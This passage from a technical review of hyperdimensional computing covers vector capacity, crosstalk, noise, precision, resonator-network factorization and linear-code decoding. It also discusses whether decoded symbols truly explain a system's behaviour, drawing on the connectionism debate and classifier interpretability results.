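The timing of clipping also affects how much of each vector can be recovered. If the system adds ten vectors and clips once at the end, each has a cosine of about 0.25 with the result. If it clips after every addition, Clarkson and colleagues prove that each step halves the earlier vectors' cosine with the result. After ten vectors, the last one added has a cosine of 0.5, but the first has a cosine of only 0.002, which at 10,000 entries is smaller than the typical cosine of two unrelated vectors. A reader could therefore find the recent items easily but could not find the oldest ones.

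Nesting uses up capacity even without clipping. If each field of a ten-field record holds another ten-field record, and each field of those holds a third, the whole expands to a sum of 1,000 products. With 10,000 entries, more than half the readouts from the innermost level would be wrong.

Similar symbols are harder to separate than random ones. If a wrong symbol has a cosine of c with the right one, the gap between their scores shrinks, although most of the crosstalk raises or lowers both scores together. The net effect is the same as shortening the vector from D to (1 − c)D entries. For example, if the symbols for 7 and 8 have a cosine of 0.98 and 7 is stored in a 10,000-entry vector with 49 other items, 8 will score higher than 7 about 8% of the time. These mistakes are mild, since the reader gets a neighbouring value instead of an unrelated symbol.

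Crosstalk is worse when all the symbols resemble one another, because it adds up instead of cancelling. Iwata, Srisuthep and Sunada (2026) met this problem in *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder*, where they made hypervectors by shining laser light through a scattering material and photographing the speckle pattern. Patterns from different inputs had a correlation of about 0.5, or 0.4 after a simple brightness threshold. If 50 stored symbols each had a cosine of 0.4 with an absent one, the absent symbol would score about 20D, while a symbol stored alone scores only D.

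The researchers removed most of the correlation by using only the fifth most significant bit of each pixel's brightness. The number of pairs they could store then grew in proportion to the vector's length, as it does with ideal random vectors.

### Chunks and clean-up

The usual remedy for an overfull vector is to split its contents into chunks. The system stores each chunk as a separate vector in the clean-up memory, and the main record contains only one term per chunk. To read an item, the reader first unbinds its chunk from the main record, which gives a noisy copy. Clean-up replaces this with the exact stored copy, which the reader then decodes, so crosstalk does not build up from level to level. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* requires that programs be able to add new entries to this memory.

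Chunking makes each vector shorter but saves little or no storage overall. Under Frady and colleagues' rule, a single vector needs about 43,000 entries to hold 1,000 items from a codebook of 1,000 symbols with a 1% error rate. Splitting the items into groups of ten, and the groups into larger groups of ten, takes 111 vectors of about 430 entries each, or 48,000 numbers in total. The extra capacity comes from the clean-up memory, which has to grow with the data.

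A reader who goes down three levels can make a mistake at each one. An error near the top leads to the wrong chunk, and everything in that chunk will still decode cleanly.

### Noise from the hardware

Crosstalk occurs even on a perfect computer. It is a fixed property of the vector, so reading the vector again gives the same error. Hardware noise may change between readings, in which case averaging several readings reduces it.

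Frady and colleagues show that adding random noise with variance σ² to each entry at readout has the same effect as storing σ² more symbols, so noise with a variance of 10 takes up as much capacity as ten extra symbols. If a fraction p of the entries change sign, the vector's effective length falls to about (1 − 2p)² of the original. Flipping 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the length, and flipping a third leaves 11%.

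Kanerva's calculation that a 10,000-bit vector stays recognisable after a third of its bits change therefore applies to a vector that stands for one symbol. A vector filled to capacity would have to be about nine times as long to survive the same damage.

This tolerance applies to random damage. Thomas and colleagues also consider an adversary who chooses the changes. The adversary can bring a stored symbol down to the threshold for being present by subtracting half of its vector from the sum. In a sum of 50 symbols, that changes the sum by only about 7% of its length.

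Physical devices lose accuracy for several reasons at once. Iwata and colleagues' optical system classified 99% of handwritten digits correctly in simulation but 88% in the experiment. They attribute the gap to fluctuations in detection, drift over time, and differences between real speckle and the ideal random model.

### Low precision

Rounding is another kind of error, and it often costs surprisingly little. Snyder, Poursiami and Parsa (2026), in *How Much Precision Does FHRR Need?*, studied phase vectors in which each angle can take only 2ᴺ values, where N is the number of bits. At a fixed vector length, they found that capacity falls by a factor close to

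[sin(π/2ᴺ) / (π/2ᴺ)]²

This is about 0.41 for one bit and 0.81 for two. With four bits or more, the rounded vectors stayed within 3% of full precision.

With a fixed number of bits, a vector can store many more pairs if it has more entries at lower precision. Snyder and colleagues gave each symbol 16,384 bits and required 95% accuracy with 1,024 candidates. Standard floating-point vectors had 256 entries and stored about 17 pairs. Vectors with two-bit entries had 8,192 entries and stored about 427 pairs, roughly 25 times as many.

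That ratio is large partly because the baseline is the standard format, which wastefully uses 64 bits for a single angle. A more compact format, which uses four bits for each part of the complex number and leaves the sum at its natural size, stored about 166 pairs. The gain over this compact format is about 2.6 times.

Longer vectors cannot make up for every kind of rounding. Snyder and colleagues also used fractional power encoding to track a position through many small displacements. With eight-bit phases, the system followed a path of 100 steps but failed by 1,000, because each step was so small that every change in angle rounded to zero. Lengthening the vectors did not help, but keeping eight more bits during the addition and rounding only the stored result did. Coarse phases also impair the recovery of a product's factors more than the retrieval of stored pairs.

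### What a reader sees when a vector is too full

Clean-up always returns an exact codebook vector, even when the match is poor, so the returned symbol alone can't show whether it is right. The similarity scores can indicate a likely error. The table shows typical scores for a vector of 1,000 entries and a codebook with 1,000 wrong symbols.

| Items stored | Cosine of the right symbol | Highest cosine of a wrong symbol | Wrong readouts |
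|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | practically none |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | about 0.01% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 83% |

As a vector holds more symbols, the right symbol's cosine falls towards the fixed background level of the wrong ones. Kleyko and colleagues therefore use the gap between the two highest cosines as a measure of confidence in decoding. Someone who sees only the winning symbol has no warning when that gap is small. With random codebook vectors, errors also don't depend on meaning, so a reader would notice if "red" came back as "Washington" but could miss it if "red" came back as "blue".

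A threshold can make the system return "nothing found" instead of a weak match, but it also introduces errors. If the system accepts only cosines above 0.12 when reading the 50-item vector, it rejects about a quarter of the correct answers. It still returns a symbol about 7% of the time when queried for a role that the record does not contain.

Similarity scores reveal crosstalk at the last step of a readout, but not earlier mistakes, which can leave the gap as wide as ever. A reader who has landed in the wrong chunk sees strong matches for everything inside it. In the tracking experiment, rounding left the stored vector unchanged throughout a route of 10,000 steps, so it still matched the starting point perfectly and a reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

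### A fixed vector and a growing memory

*Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) describes fixed-length binding as an approximation to tensor products. This kind of binding keeps vectors from growing but introduces crosstalk.

A transformer's memory instead grows with the text. For each token so far, a standard transformer stores two vectors in every layer: a key, which attention uses to compute the token's relevance, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries would store about 262,000 numbers per token, although many current models share or compress these vectors. A text of 1,000 tokens would require about 262 million numbers, compared with 10,000 for a typical hypervector.

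A transformer keeps each token in its own place, so adding another does not disturb what is already stored. Some interference can still occur during reading, because attention returns a weighted mixture and irrelevant tokens rarely get a weight of exactly zero. This storage is more like a VSA's clean-up memory than a single superposition, so it is fairer to compare a transformer with a VSA and its stored chunks together. In that comparison, both memories grow.

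A system that keeps everything in one vector has to forget older items as it adds new ones. Frady and colleagues analyse a version that shrinks the old contents slightly before adding each new item. If the values in a 10,000-entry vector shrink by 1% at each step, their formula implies that a reader can recover about the last 110 letters with at least 99% accuracy. For letters 200 steps back, about half the readouts are wrong, and older letters soon fade into the noise.

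A transformer's hidden state for a single token also has a fixed length, and there is evidence that trained networks pack more features into it than it has entries. Anyone trying to read those features has to deal with crosstalk too, but without a codebook that lists the possible features.

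## Decoding: what a reader must know to recover the symbols

How hard it is to decode a hypervector depends on what the reader already has. Someone who has the codebook and knows which role to ask about needs one unbinding and one search. Someone who has the codebook but knows none of the symbols in a product has to find them all at once. Someone with only the vector, as is usual with a trained neural network, has to work out what the symbols are, what they mean and how the system combined them.

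### Clean-up as a search

When the reader knows the role, unbinding takes one multiplication per entry, and almost all the computation is in the clean-up search through the codebook. Searching 1,000 symbols of 10,000 entries each takes 10 million multiplications per readout. Searching Rahimi's billion items would take 10 trillion, and the codebook would fill 1.25 terabytes even at one bit per entry.

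Raviv (2024), in *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing*, timed this kind of search in Python. With vectors of 1,000 entries, searching 16,384 codebook vectors took about 160 seconds, and searching 262,144 took about 2,570 seconds. Faster code would reduce both times, but search time would still grow in proportion to the size of the codebook.

Other steps also affect what the reader recovers. In *HyperSpace*, Snyder, Capodieci and colleagues (2026) built a software framework that lets researchers change each step separately. They tested it on maps like those robots use to plan routes, with a travel cost for each of 784 grid squares. The system binds a code for each square's position to a code for its travel cost, then adds all the pairs into one vector of 8,096 entries. To read the travel cost at a location, it unbinds the position code, cleans up the result and converts it to a number.

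The encoding determines what a reader can recover. Fractional power encoding gives neighbouring positions similar codes, so unbinding one position can also bring in some of its neighbours' costs. On a smooth map, this mostly blurs the answer. A reader can also query positions between the stored ones, but the system returns a number even where nothing is stored. Circular convolution and phase vectors gave similar maps in similar total times, but the circular convolution maps were slightly noisier near steep changes in cost, and phase vectors took twice the memory.

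Snyder and colleagues found that the system ran fastest without clean-up but made larger errors. They tested two clean-up methods, both of which repeatedly replace the noisy vector with a blend of codebook vectors, weighted by similarity. This reduced the errors but added running time that grew with codebook size and the number of repetitions. In many configurations, comparing vectors with the codebook, rather than binding them, took up most of the running time.

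For the last step, one decoder averages the costs listed in the codebook, giving more weight to those whose vectors match best, so it can never return a cost outside the listed range. Another is a neural network trained to convert vectors into costs. After 10 to 20 seconds of training, it was more accurate than the codebook decoder and at least as fast. But the network returns only a number, while the codebook decoder also lets a reader see how well each listed cost matched.

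### Products with no known factor

Unbinding exposes a single symbol only if the reader knows everything else in the product. Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020), in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, show how this fails with a tree that has a label on each leaf. The tree's vector is a sum with one product per leaf. If a reader reaches leaf c by turning right, right and left, its product is

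c × right × P(right) × P(P(left))

where P is a shuffle that marks the level of each turn. To find out what is at the end of that path, the reader unbinds the three turns and gets c plus noise. To find out where c is, the reader unbinds c and gets

right × P(right) × P(P(left)) + noise

This vector resembles none of its three factors, so clean-up with the vectors for single turns cannot identify them.

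The direct solution is to list every possible product and search the list. Three factors with 100 candidates each have a million possible products. Four factors have 100 million, which would take about 125 gigabytes to store at 10,000 bits each. The four codebooks contain only 400 vectors. According to Frady and colleagues, earlier applications mostly avoided the problem by keeping structures shallow, or checked every combination.

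### The resonator network

Their alternative, the resonator network, needs only the separate codebooks. Suppose that s is the product of a shape, a colour and a position, with 100 candidates for each. The network works as follows:

1. It starts with a guess for each factor that includes every candidate. The first guess for the shape is the sum of all 100 shape vectors, clipped to +1 and −1, and the guesses for colour and position start the same way.
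2. It multiplies s by the current guesses for colour and position. Multiplication distributes over addition, so this tests all 10,000 colour–position pairs at once and gives a noisy estimate of the shape.
3. It compares the estimate with each of the 100 shape vectors, adds those vectors together weighted by their scores, and clips the sum. The result is the new guess for the shape.
4. It updates the colour and the position in the same way.
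5. It repeats these updates until the guesses stop changing, then returns the codebook vector nearest to each guess.

With the shape candidates as the columns of a matrix X, steps 2 and 3 are

new shape guess = sign(X Xᵀ (s × colour guess × position guess))

The first round provides very little information. With vectors of 2,000 entries, the right shape has an average cosine of only about 0.006 with the first estimate, while crosstalk typically shifts every score by about 0.02, so the early estimates jump around. Once the colour estimate moves closer to the right colour, the next shape estimate is less noisy, which in turn improves the colour estimate. The factors then settle almost together, which Frady and colleagues describe as happening "as if in a moment of insight".

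The method also works on sums of products. Frady and colleagues used it to read pictures of up to three coloured digits, encoding each scene as a single vector of 500 entries. Ten digits, seven colours and nine positions allow 630 objects and about 250 million scenes. Once the resonator settles on one object, the system subtracts that object from the scene vector and repeats the search on what remains.

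Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019), in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*, measured how many possible products a resonator can handle. They required it to get 99% of factors right using at most one round per thousand possible products. The largest number it could handle grew roughly with the square of the vector length. By their fitted curve for three factors, vectors with about 1,700 entries are enough for a million products, and vectors with 4,000 entries are enough for about 19 million. Six optimisation methods had limits roughly a hundred times lower.

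Kent and colleagues observed the quadratic growth in simulations but could not derive it. They also could not explain why resonators handle the most products with three factors when vectors are long. The results apply to random codebooks of equal size, and the limit can fall sharply if one codebook is 10 or 20 times larger than another.

### Cycles and wrong answers

A resonator is not guaranteed to settle. When the number of products is below the limit, it nearly always settles on the right answer. As the number grows beyond the limit, more runs keep changing until they are stopped, and their answers are wrong. The runs that do settle are still right. When the number is far above the limit, the network again settles or falls into a cycle, but on wrong answers.

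A settled network is therefore good evidence that the factors are right only if the reader knows that the problem is small enough. The reader can also check the factors quickly by multiplying them together and comparing the result with s. If s is a single exact product, the right factors reproduce it perfectly, while the product of a wrong combination has a cosine near zero with s. Some noise in s is tolerable, and for problems well below the limit, Kent and colleagues could often recover the right factors after flipping 30% of its entries.

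In *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations* (2022), Langenegger, Karunaratne and colleagues at IBM and ETH Zurich described a way to help a resonator escape cycles. A standard resonator involves no randomness, so if its guesses return to an earlier state, it repeats the same sequence forever. The researchers stored the codebooks in memory devices that represent each value by its electrical conductance. Applying a vector as voltages produces currents that add up to its dot products with all the codebook vectors at once. The devices are slightly random, and this noise can push the guesses out of a cycle. The researchers also set weak similarity scores to zero before forming each new guess.

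One test of the IBM system used vectors of only 256 entries and three codebooks of 256 candidates each, which give 16.8 million possible products. The standard resonator solved none of the 5,000 test problems, while the IBM system reached 99.71% accuracy in an average of 3,312 rounds. That is about 2.5 million comparisons with codebook vectors, roughly a seventh of the number needed to check every product. The rest of the speed comes from hardware that makes many comparisons at once.

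The noise's contribution is less clear. A digital design with the same threshold but no noise reached 95.76%, which suggests that the threshold was mostly responsible for the accuracy. But when Langenegger and colleagues simulated their devices without noise, accuracy was only 25.4%. A later design, *H3DFact* (2024), also computes inside memory and uses a three-dimensional chip to factorize larger problems.

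### Exact decoding with linear codes

If the codebooks have a suitable structure, a reader can recover the factors without a search. Raviv uses linear codes, in which every codebook vector is an XOR of a few basis vectors. The example below has two basis vectors for colour (red and blue) and two for shape (circle and square). Real vectors would have hundreds of bits.

| Symbol | Vector |
|---|---|
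| red | 100110 |
| blue | 010101 |
| green = red XOR blue | 110011 |
| circle | 001011 |
| square | 101010 |
| triangle = circle XOR square | 100001 |

Binding green to circle gives 111000. To decode this vector, the reader asks which basis vectors it contains. Let r, b, c and q be 1 if red, blue, circle and square are present and 0 if not. Each bit of the vector gives one equation:

- Bit 2: b = 1
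- Bit 4: r XOR b = 0, so r = 1
- Bit 1: r XOR q = 1, so q = 0
- Bit 3: c XOR q = 1, so c = 1

The vector contains red, blue and circle, and red XOR blue is green, so the object is a green circle. Only one combination of basis vectors produces this vector, as long as no basis vector is an XOR of others. The reader needs to store only seven basis vectors to define a codebook of 128.

Raviv tested the method on vectors of 500 to 2,000 bits, with three to five factors and 8 to 128 candidates for each. It always found valid factors, in under 0.2 seconds. A resonator succeeded in 40% of trials on the easiest 500-bit problem, which had only 512 products, and in almost none on the harder ones.

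This comparison is weak evidence about resonators with random codebooks. A resonator usually starts from the sum of all candidates, which is zero at most positions in a linear codebook because exactly half the vectors have +1 there and half have −1. Raviv also ran only ten trials per setting, and counted the resonator as failing if listing the codebook alone took ten times as long as his whole method.

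Linear codes also have drawbacks. Red XOR blue is exactly green, so a reader cannot tell red bound with blue from green alone, whereas with random codebooks the product would resemble no colour. Noise is a greater problem, because one wrong bit will usually leave the equations without a solution, and removing noise from a random linear code is computationally hard in general. A resonator can work directly on a noisy product.

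Raviv uses the equations to shorten the search when decoding a sum of several vectors. If five +1/−1 vectors add up to 5 at some position, all five must have +1 there, which rules out the vectors with −1 there, about half the codebook. With 4,096 codebook vectors of 500 entries, this reduced the time for a sum of five from 20.3 seconds to 1.3. The saving shrinks as the sum grows, because five random vectors all agree at about one position in 16, but nine agree at only about one in 256.

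### Without a codebook

A reader without a codebook has too many possible answers. For any +1/−1 vector s and any other +1/−1 vector x,

s = x × (x × s)

because x cancels itself. A vector of 10,000 entries therefore splits exactly into two factors in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways. Factorization has a single answer only when the codebooks exclude all the others.

Sums are ambiguous too. The record of the red circle can be written in two ways:

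shape × circle + colour × red = ½ (shape + colour) × (circle + red) + ½ (shape − colour) × (circle − red)

Both sides of the equation are the same list of numbers, but the left side pairs each role with its filler, while the right side pairs blends of roles with blends of fillers. To choose the left side, a reader must know which vectors count as symbols. The equation holds for both circular convolution and Smolensky's outer products.

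Outer products of three or more vectors are an exception. Kent and colleagues explain that, under mild conditions, only one set of vectors can produce a given sum of such products, ignoring order and scale, so in principle a reader could recover the vectors without a codebook. But this requires the whole table of products, which contains a billion numbers for three vectors of 1,000 entries. Entry-by-entry multiplication keeps only 1,000 of those numbers, too few to identify the vectors uniquely.

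A reader who found the right vectors would still not know which symbol each one represents. Swapping the labels "red" and "blue" in a codebook changes none of the vectors or their similarities, so no calculation on the vectors can reveal the swap. The labels have to come from outside the vectors, such as from examples of red and blue objects.

The reader must also know how the designer built the structure. Frady and colleagues had to fix the maximum search depth in advance, because the resonator needs a separate guess for each level of the tree. They chose five levels and added a "stop" symbol, a vector of all 1s, for leaves higher up. That network could not return a path with six turns, even if the tree contained one.

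To read a neural network's output with a resonator, researchers train the network to use a codebook and structure they have chosen. For the coloured digits, Frady and colleagues chose the symbol vectors first, built the correct scene vector for each of 100,000 images, and trained a network to produce those vectors. The resonator could then correct many of the network's errors. Langenegger and colleagues trained an image network in the same way and recovered the right combination of attributes, out of 1,200 possible, for 99.42% of 1,000 test images.

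To decode a standard language model this way, a researcher has to choose a codebook of concepts and train a separate mapping from the model's hidden states to the codebook's vectors. A concept missing from the codebook cannot appear in the readout, however strongly the hidden state represents it.

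## When a decoded symbol explains what a system does

If a reader has the right codebook and clean-up returns "red" by a wide margin, the reader knows what the vector contains but may still not know why the system did what it did next. Olshausen's comparison with an airplane depends on knowing why. The comparison implies four conditions, which can be turned into tests.

### Four tests

The example in the table is a machine that sorts toy blocks. A camera network writes a record of each block, such as colour × red + shape × circle, and an arm drops red blocks into the left bin and all others into the right bin. Each row describes a version of this machine that fails one test and passes the other three.

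| Test | Question | A machine that fails only this test |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Can a reader recover the symbols? | The manufacturer keeps the codebook secret. The arm works as intended, but no outsider can read the records. |
| Complete | Do the symbols include everything that affects the result? | The network also adds a faint signal for glossy blocks, which has no codebook entry. The arm puts glossy blocks on the left whatever their colour. |
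| Causal | Does the system act on the symbols? | The record is accurate, but it only goes to a display. The arm takes its orders from a separate colour sensor. |
| Correctly labelled | Do the symbols mean what their names say? | Every red block in training was also large, and the network learned to write "red" for large blocks. It sends small red blocks to the right. |

Decoding vectors covers only one of the four tests, and each test needs its own evidence. To check that records are decodable, an engineer can encode known contents and read them back. To test whether a symbol affects behavior, the engineer changes red to blue in the record, without touching the block, and watches the arm. To test completeness, the engineer keeps the decoded symbols fixed, varies the rest of the vector, and sees whether the arm's behavior changes. To check the labels, the engineer compares records with real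 blocks, including kinds missing from training.

### The argument for transparency

*The blessing of dimensionality*, a survey of the field, makes the same claim as the Quanta Magazine article, that the algebra itself shows why a system chose its answer. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system builds its state only from codebook vectors, by known operations.
2. A reader can undo those operations.
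3. The system's later steps act on the parts that the reader recovers.
4. The labels in the codebook are right.

If all four are true, reading the state reveals the system's reasoning.

They can all be true of a small system. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II*, describe a turnstile whose rules fit in one vector. Pushing it leaves it locked, and a token unlocks it until the next push. With P as a fixed shuffle, the rules are

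rules = push × locked × P(locked) + token × locked × P(unlocked) + push × unlocked × P(locked) + token × unlocked × P(unlocked)

When someone puts a token into the locked turnstile, the system multiplies this vector by token × locked and reverses the shuffle. The result is unlocked plus three noise terms, and has a cosine of about 0.5 with unlocked. Clean-up returns the exact vector for unlocked, which becomes the current state for the next step. If an engineer overwrote that vector with locked, the gate would stay shut. Here the decoded symbol explains what happens next, provided the sensor in the coin slot detects tokens.

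A reader can undo the operations only if the vector is long enough for its contents and the reader has the codebook. In 1990, Jerry Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin raised the more basic objection that a vector can be split into parts in many ways. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that the same is true of written sentences. The string "Jack loves Jill" could be divided into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A symbolic system divides it correctly because its design treats spaces as boundaries, and a tensor product network can likewise have the right roles and fillers built in. This reply works for a system whose designer chose the parts, but it doesn't help with a trained network, where the reader is still trying to find the right division.

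### What clean-up throws away

The premise that the state contains only codebook vectors can fail without any visible sign. Take two states of 10,000 entries each:

- State A = colour × red + shape × circle
- State B = colour × red + shape × circle + 0.1 × w

Here w is a random +1/−1 vector that is not in the codebook. Both states decode to a red circle. The expected cosine for red is 0.707 in state A and 0.705 in state B, too small a difference for a reader to notice.

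Suppose the next component multiplies each entry of the state by the matching entry of w, adds up the products, and turns left if the total exceeds 500 and right otherwise. State B gives a total of about 1,000, while state A gives a total that is typically within about 140 of zero. The system therefore turns left in state B and right in state A, although the decoded record is the same for both because clean-up discarded the only difference between them.

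Each unit in an ordinary neural network layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the layer receives the raw hypervector, training can give it weights that respond to directions outside the codebook. The turnstile avoids this problem because its next step receives only the cleaned-up symbol, without the remainder of the hypervector.

A reader can also look for a remainder by re-encoding the decoded symbols and subtracting the result from the state. Subtracting the red circle from state B leaves 0.1 × w. This shows that the readout is incomplete, but not what the missing part means or whether the system uses it.

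Guarini describes a dispute about incomplete symbolic accounts. Smolensky held that in some networks only the equations for individual units predict behavior exactly, and that a symbolic description is approximate. Fodor and McLaughlin answered that a science can be legitimate even when a lower level gives more precise predictions, as with chemistry and quantum mechanics. Guarini points out that a symbolic program on flawless hardware can be described completely in terms of its symbols, while Smolensky's networks still could not be. An approximate account can still be useful, but a reader can't tell from the symbols alone when it will fail.

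### Whether a bound symbol can cause anything

The causal premise was central to the debate that Fodor and Pylyshyn began in 1988 with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. The paper compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds an expression of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The symbol A is a physical part of the longer expression, and the machine's next step depends on that part. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". It reaches the same answer, but its "A and B" node has no parts. The label has parts, but changing it would not affect how the network runs.

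Fodor and Pylyshyn count a system as symbolic only if the structure of its symbols causes its behaviour. They argue that networks without structured symbols cannot explain why people who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". In their view, a network with structured symbols would just be new hardware for a symbolic system.

Smolensky used the tensor product to bind the same fillers to different roles, so one network can represent Jack loving Jill, Jill loving Jack, or either of them loving themselves. He argued that such a network has structure without being a conventional symbol system.

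Fodor and McLaughlin replied that the parts of a tensor product are not really present in it. Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997) quotes their definition, by which one expression is a classical part of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token a symbol is to produce a physical instance of it, as writing "Jack loves Jill" produces the word "Jack". The tensor product worked out earlier for a red circle was a table of the numbers 7, −3, 4 and 2. Neither the filler circle, (2, 3), nor red, (5, 1), is a row or column of that table. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that absent parts cannot cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to them.

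The philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality that this reply conflates. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts, as a sentence contains words. In functional compositionality, reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover them, but the whole need not contain them. Tensor products and hypervectors are compositional in the functional sense.

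The example of the dollar of Mexico shows that a symbol can affect the answer without being present in this literal way. The system multiplies the US record by the Mexican record and then by dollar. It never unbinds or cleans up currency, so the currency vector never appears on its own during the calculation. But suppose an engineer replaces currency with an unrelated role in the US record only. The term that used to reduce to peso is now

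new role × currency × peso

which resembles nothing in the codebook, and the system no longer finds the answer. Currency therefore makes a difference to the result even though the system never produces it separately. Fodor and McLaughlin's step from "not tokened" to "not causal" fails for this system.

Their argument does establish the narrower point that a reader being able to extract a part does not show that the system uses it. A program can write hypervectors to a log that nothing reads, and every entry will still decode. In the Mexican example, the evidence that currency matters comes from the multiplication that follows and from the effect of changing the role, not from the record alone.

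Van Gelder and Smolensky show that a system can process structure without storing its parts side by side, but not that any particular trained network does so. Aydede describes a network by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack that learns to compress the vectors for A, "and" and B into one vector a third of their combined size, then to reconstruct all three. Successful reconstruction shows that the information survives compression. Aydede argued that experiments would have to determine whether another network could work directly on the compressed vector in a way that respects its structure. Fodor and McLaughlin had offered little beyond asking how else a network could process structure. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed to have built a network that worked directly on compressed vectors in this way.

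Guarini and Aydede also disagree about what to call a successful network. Guarini denies that it would implement a symbolic system, while Aydede counts it as a new kind of "language of thought", the inner symbol system that Fodor proposed. For someone inspecting the network, the label matters less than whether changing a decoded part changes the behaviour as predicted.

Some of Smolensky's own work leaves in doubt whether decoded symbols explain what a system does. His programme in *Symbolic Functions From Neural Computation* aims to compute symbolic functions "without computing over the symbols", using only the numerical activity of units that each help to encode several symbols. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) objected to Smolensky's claim that encoded structures explain behaviour "acausally", comparing it to the offer of a free lunch. If a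 designer says a system does not compute over its symbols, readers need separate evidence that the decoded symbols predict what the system will do.

### Wishful mnemonics

Labels were a problem for symbolic AI long before anyone applied them to hypervectors. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names that the parts' behaviour did not justify. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples.

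The vectors in a codebook work the same way whatever their labels are, so good performance can show that a vector is useful to the system without showing that its label is accurate.

The support for a label depends on how the system produces the vector. In Kanerva's language identifier, the program assigns one vector to each letter by rule, so it is certain which vector stands for "t". In the block sorter, a trained network determines when "red" is written, so only tests on real blocks can support the label. Those tests have to vary separately any properties that went together in training, such as colour and size.

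Even an accurate label can suggest more than the system encodes. The Mexican record links peso to currency, so it is fair to label that vector "peso". But a reader who sees the word also knows that people earn pesos, spend them and exchange them for dollars, and none of this is in the three role–filler pairs that the system has for each country. The system's answer shows only that dollar and peso fill the same role in two records, so it isn't evidence of knowledge about money.

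### Classifiers that add up their examples

Hyperdimensional classifiers are a practical place to apply the tests, because many systems in the field are classifiers and researchers have measured how well their features can be read. The simplest kind encodes each training example as a hypervector and adds up the vectors in each class. It then encodes a new example the same way and assigns it to the class whose summed vector is most similar. Thomas and colleagues liken the method to naive Bayes and Fisher's linear discriminant, which are classical statistical techniques.

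In *Hyperdimensional Computing: A Fast, Robust and Interpretable Paradigm for Biological Data*, Stock, Taelman and colleagues (2024) recommend the approach to biologists, who often need to know why a model reached its conclusion. They say deep learning lacks the clarity of methods such as logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature.

With the right encoder, a hyperdimensional classifier has the same kind of clarity. Suppose each example is a sum of role–filler pairs, one for each feature, with the feature's name as the role and its value as the filler. With +1/−1 vectors and unclipped sums, the similarity score between an example and a class vector C is

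score = Σⱼ valueⱼ · (nameⱼ × C)

where the dot stands for the dot product. Each term belongs to one feature, and the terms add up to the whole score with nothing left over. With 21 features and 21 possible values for each, 441 numbers per class would reproduce every score exactly. The class vector is then equivalent to a points table that anyone can read.

In *Explaining and interpreting hyperdimensional computing classifiers on tabular data* (2025), Smets, Van Leekwijck and colleagues tested a binary version of this design. They divided each feature's range into 21 levels and gave neighbouring levels vectors that differ in 250 of 10,000 bits. To profile the values typical of a class, they unbound a feature's name from the class vector and compared the result with all 21 levels, then did the same for a new example. A feature counts as important if the example's profile matches that of the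 predicted class much better than that of any other class.

The researchers checked these importance scores by removing features from each example, most important first, and tracking the classifier's margin for the correct class. If the ranking is right, the margin should fall quickly, giving a small area under the curve. They compared their ranking with a random one and with LIME, a general method that makes many slightly altered copies of an example and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. The areas below are for examples the classifier originally got right.

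| Data | Features | Classes | Test accuracy | Area, features read back | Area, LIME | Area, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal heart recordings | 21 | 3 | 74.7% | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Movements recorded by smartphone | 561 | 6 | 86.4% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Spoken letters | 617 | 26 | 90.5% | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Reading features back from the vectors gave the best ranking on all three datasets. It was also about 34 times faster than LIME on the heart recordings and 4 times faster on the spoken letters. When Smets and colleagues replaced the trained class vectors with random ones, the new importance scores had almost no correlation with the originals, so the explanations depend on what the classifier learned. The deletion test is also evidence for the causal condition, because it changes the input and measures the effect.

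The comparison with LIME is somewhat uneven. The new method selects features that separate the predicted class from its rivals, which is close to what the margin measures, while LIME was set to explain the score of the predicted class alone. The two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.56 on the heart recordings but only 0.16 and 0.13 on the larger datasets. The low correlations are more likely due to LIME's poor rankings, which were hardly better than random order on those datasets, than to the number of features. Smets and colleagues attribute them to the number of features because two methods are less likely to put a feature in exactly the same place in a long list, but rank correlation does not require exact matches and does not fall just because a list is longer.

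A class's profile may not show its typical values. After the first pass, training subtracts each misclassified example from the wrong class vector and adds it again to the right one. A class vector is then no longer a plain sum of its members, so its best-matching level may be the value that best separates the class from other classes, not the most common value.

A classifier can be inaccurate even when its explanations are faithful. In the heart data, 77.4% of the training examples were normal. If the test set had a similar share, a program that always answered "normal" would have scored higher than the classifier's 74.7%, although it would have missed every suspect or pathological case. On the spoken letters, accuracy fell from 98.1% in training to 90.5% on new examples. Smets and colleagues did not train an ordinary neural network on the same data, so these results cannot show whether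 the readable design reduces accuracy, or by how much.

### Encoders that hide the features

Many hyperdimensional classifiers use random projection instead of role–filler pairs. The designer draws one random vector mⱼ for each feature, and the encoder multiplies each vector by its feature's value xⱼ and adds the results. The encoder's next step determines whether a reader can recover the feature values.

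| Encoder | Hypervector for one example | What a reader can recover from a class vector |
|---|---|---|
| Role–filler pairs | Σⱼ nameⱼ × valueⱼ | A profile of favoured values for each feature |
| Random projection | Σⱼ xⱼmⱼ | Approximate totals or averages for each feature |
| Random projection, then sign | sign(Σⱼ xⱼmⱼ) | Rough relative sizes of the averages |
| Random projection, then cosine | cos(Σⱼ xⱼmⱼ + b), where b is a vector of random angles | No separate reading for any feature |

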